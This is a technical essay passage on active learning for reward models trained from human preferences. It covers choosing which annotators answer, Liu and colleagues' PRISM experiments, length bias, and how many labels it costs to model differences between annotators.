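The crowd-worker test in the appendix to Zhou and Biyik's paper may be an example of the problem. None of their five methods predicted the workers' answers well, with either random or chosen queries. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences. Their Kalman filter, designed for a single annotator, cannot represent such differences because it assumes a belief with a single peak. The cause remains uncertain because the test does not separate disagreement from careless answers.

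### Choosing who answers

If annotators differ in reliability, an algorithm can choose the annotator as well as the pair of outputs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each annotator a separate reliability b for each topic. The reliability multiplies the reward margin, so an answer contributes this much Fisher information:

b² · p(1 − p) · zzᵀ, where p = σ(b × margin)

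At each step, the algorithm picks the pair of query and annotator that most increases the determinant of the total information matrix, as in D-optimal design.

The most reliable annotator is not always the best choice. At a margin of 0.5, an annotator with b = 2 provides over three times as much information as one with b = 1. At a margin of 3, the more reliable annotator provides only about a fifth as much as the other, because their answer is almost certain in advance. The algorithm can send close pairs to reliable annotators and clearer pairs to less reliable ones. For example, Liu and colleagues advise against asking only lawyers and judges about legal questions.

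Liu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation and on PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of outputs from several language models. In the simulation, the annotators followed the model that the method assumes, and the reward had five features. For PRISM, they turned the ratings into 42,306 comparisons and used at most 5,000 labels to fit a reward that was linear in 3,072 features from Gemma 7B. They then used the learned reward to choose among two to four outputs per prompt, and averaged the human ratings of the chosen outputs. One of the baselines was APO, a rule from Das and colleagues that queries the comparison with the least certain margin.

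| What the algorithm chose | Reward error, simulation | Human rating, batches of 50 | Human rating, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and annotators | 1.29 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Queries only | 1.34 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Annotators only | 2.11 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Queries only, with APO | 1.75 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Neither | 2.96 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, choosing the queries accounted for nearly all the improvement. With human ratings, choosing only the queries did slightly worse than random selection, and APO did worse still. APO's reward model was less accurate than the random baseline on all nine public test sets, at both batch sizes. Choosing queries and annotators together beat random selection, but only by 1.0 and 0.5 points.

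One explanation is that people do not follow the answer model as closely as simulated annotators do. But the two tests also differ in the number of features, and Liu and colleagues did not vary this separately from the type of annotator. Zhao and Jun found that chosen queries improved a reward model on recorded human answers, so human labels do not always remove the benefit.

PRISM also cannot fully test the choice of annotator. Each comparison includes the profile of the person who gave the ratings, but not how someone else would have answered. In live data collection, an algorithm could send the same pair to different people.

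### What it costs to model people

Defenders of the Bayesian approach can attribute these problems to a poor answer model rather than to keeping a belief about the reward. If the model includes noise, bias and differences between annotators, the belief will stay appropriately uncertain. This is a good reply, but a better model usually needs more labels.

If annotators are half as reliable as assumed, each answer about a close pair provides a quarter of the information, so the same precision takes four times as many answers. Pairs with larger margins can partly compensate, if the candidate pool contains them. Each person's threshold for answering "about equal" can also be learned. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, learning it worked better than forcing a choice, but not as well as knowing it in advance.

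Developers can account for annotators' bias toward longer outputs by adding a parameter for it. The number of extra labels this requires depends on how closely length and quality are correlated. Suppose the pairs are all about equally uncertain, and the two outputs in each pair differ by one unit in both length and quality. If the better output is longer in half the pairs, the parameter requires no extra labels. If it is longer in 90% of them, estimating the weight on quality to the same precision takes 2.8 times as many labels. If it is always longer, no number of labels is enough to estimate that weight.

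Learning a separate reward for each of ten groups of annotators takes about ten times as many labels as learning a single reward with the same precision, unless the groups share some of what the model learns. Sharing can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. With 4,096 output features and 20 facts about each annotator, a full table of weights has 81,920 entries. If people differ in only a few ways, a rank-2 version with about 8,200 parameters may be enough, though that is still twice as many as a single reward needs.

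Choosing annotators has a similar drawback. On PRISM, Liu and colleagues sorted people into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics, which gives 308 reliabilities, one for each group on each topic. They set every group's reliability on the first topic to 1, which assumes that all groups are equally reliable there. They had to estimate the other 294 from preference data before the algorithm could start choosing its 5,000 labels. They warn that limited data can make these estimates noisy and that developers may need to collect extra labels for calibration.

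In a simulation, the method remained stable when Liu and colleagues deliberately gave it wrong values for the annotators' reliability. But they tested only values that were too high, and the errors affected only which queries and annotators the algorithm chose. They also assume that reliability stays constant, so the model cannot account for an annotator who becomes tired or more skilled.

Comparisons can measure how strongly an output's length affects people's choices, but even unlimited comparisons cannot show whether a preference for length is a bias or something users really want. Developers must decide whether that effect belongs in the intended reward, and for this they need other evidence, such as expert checks of whether the longer outputs are more accurate.
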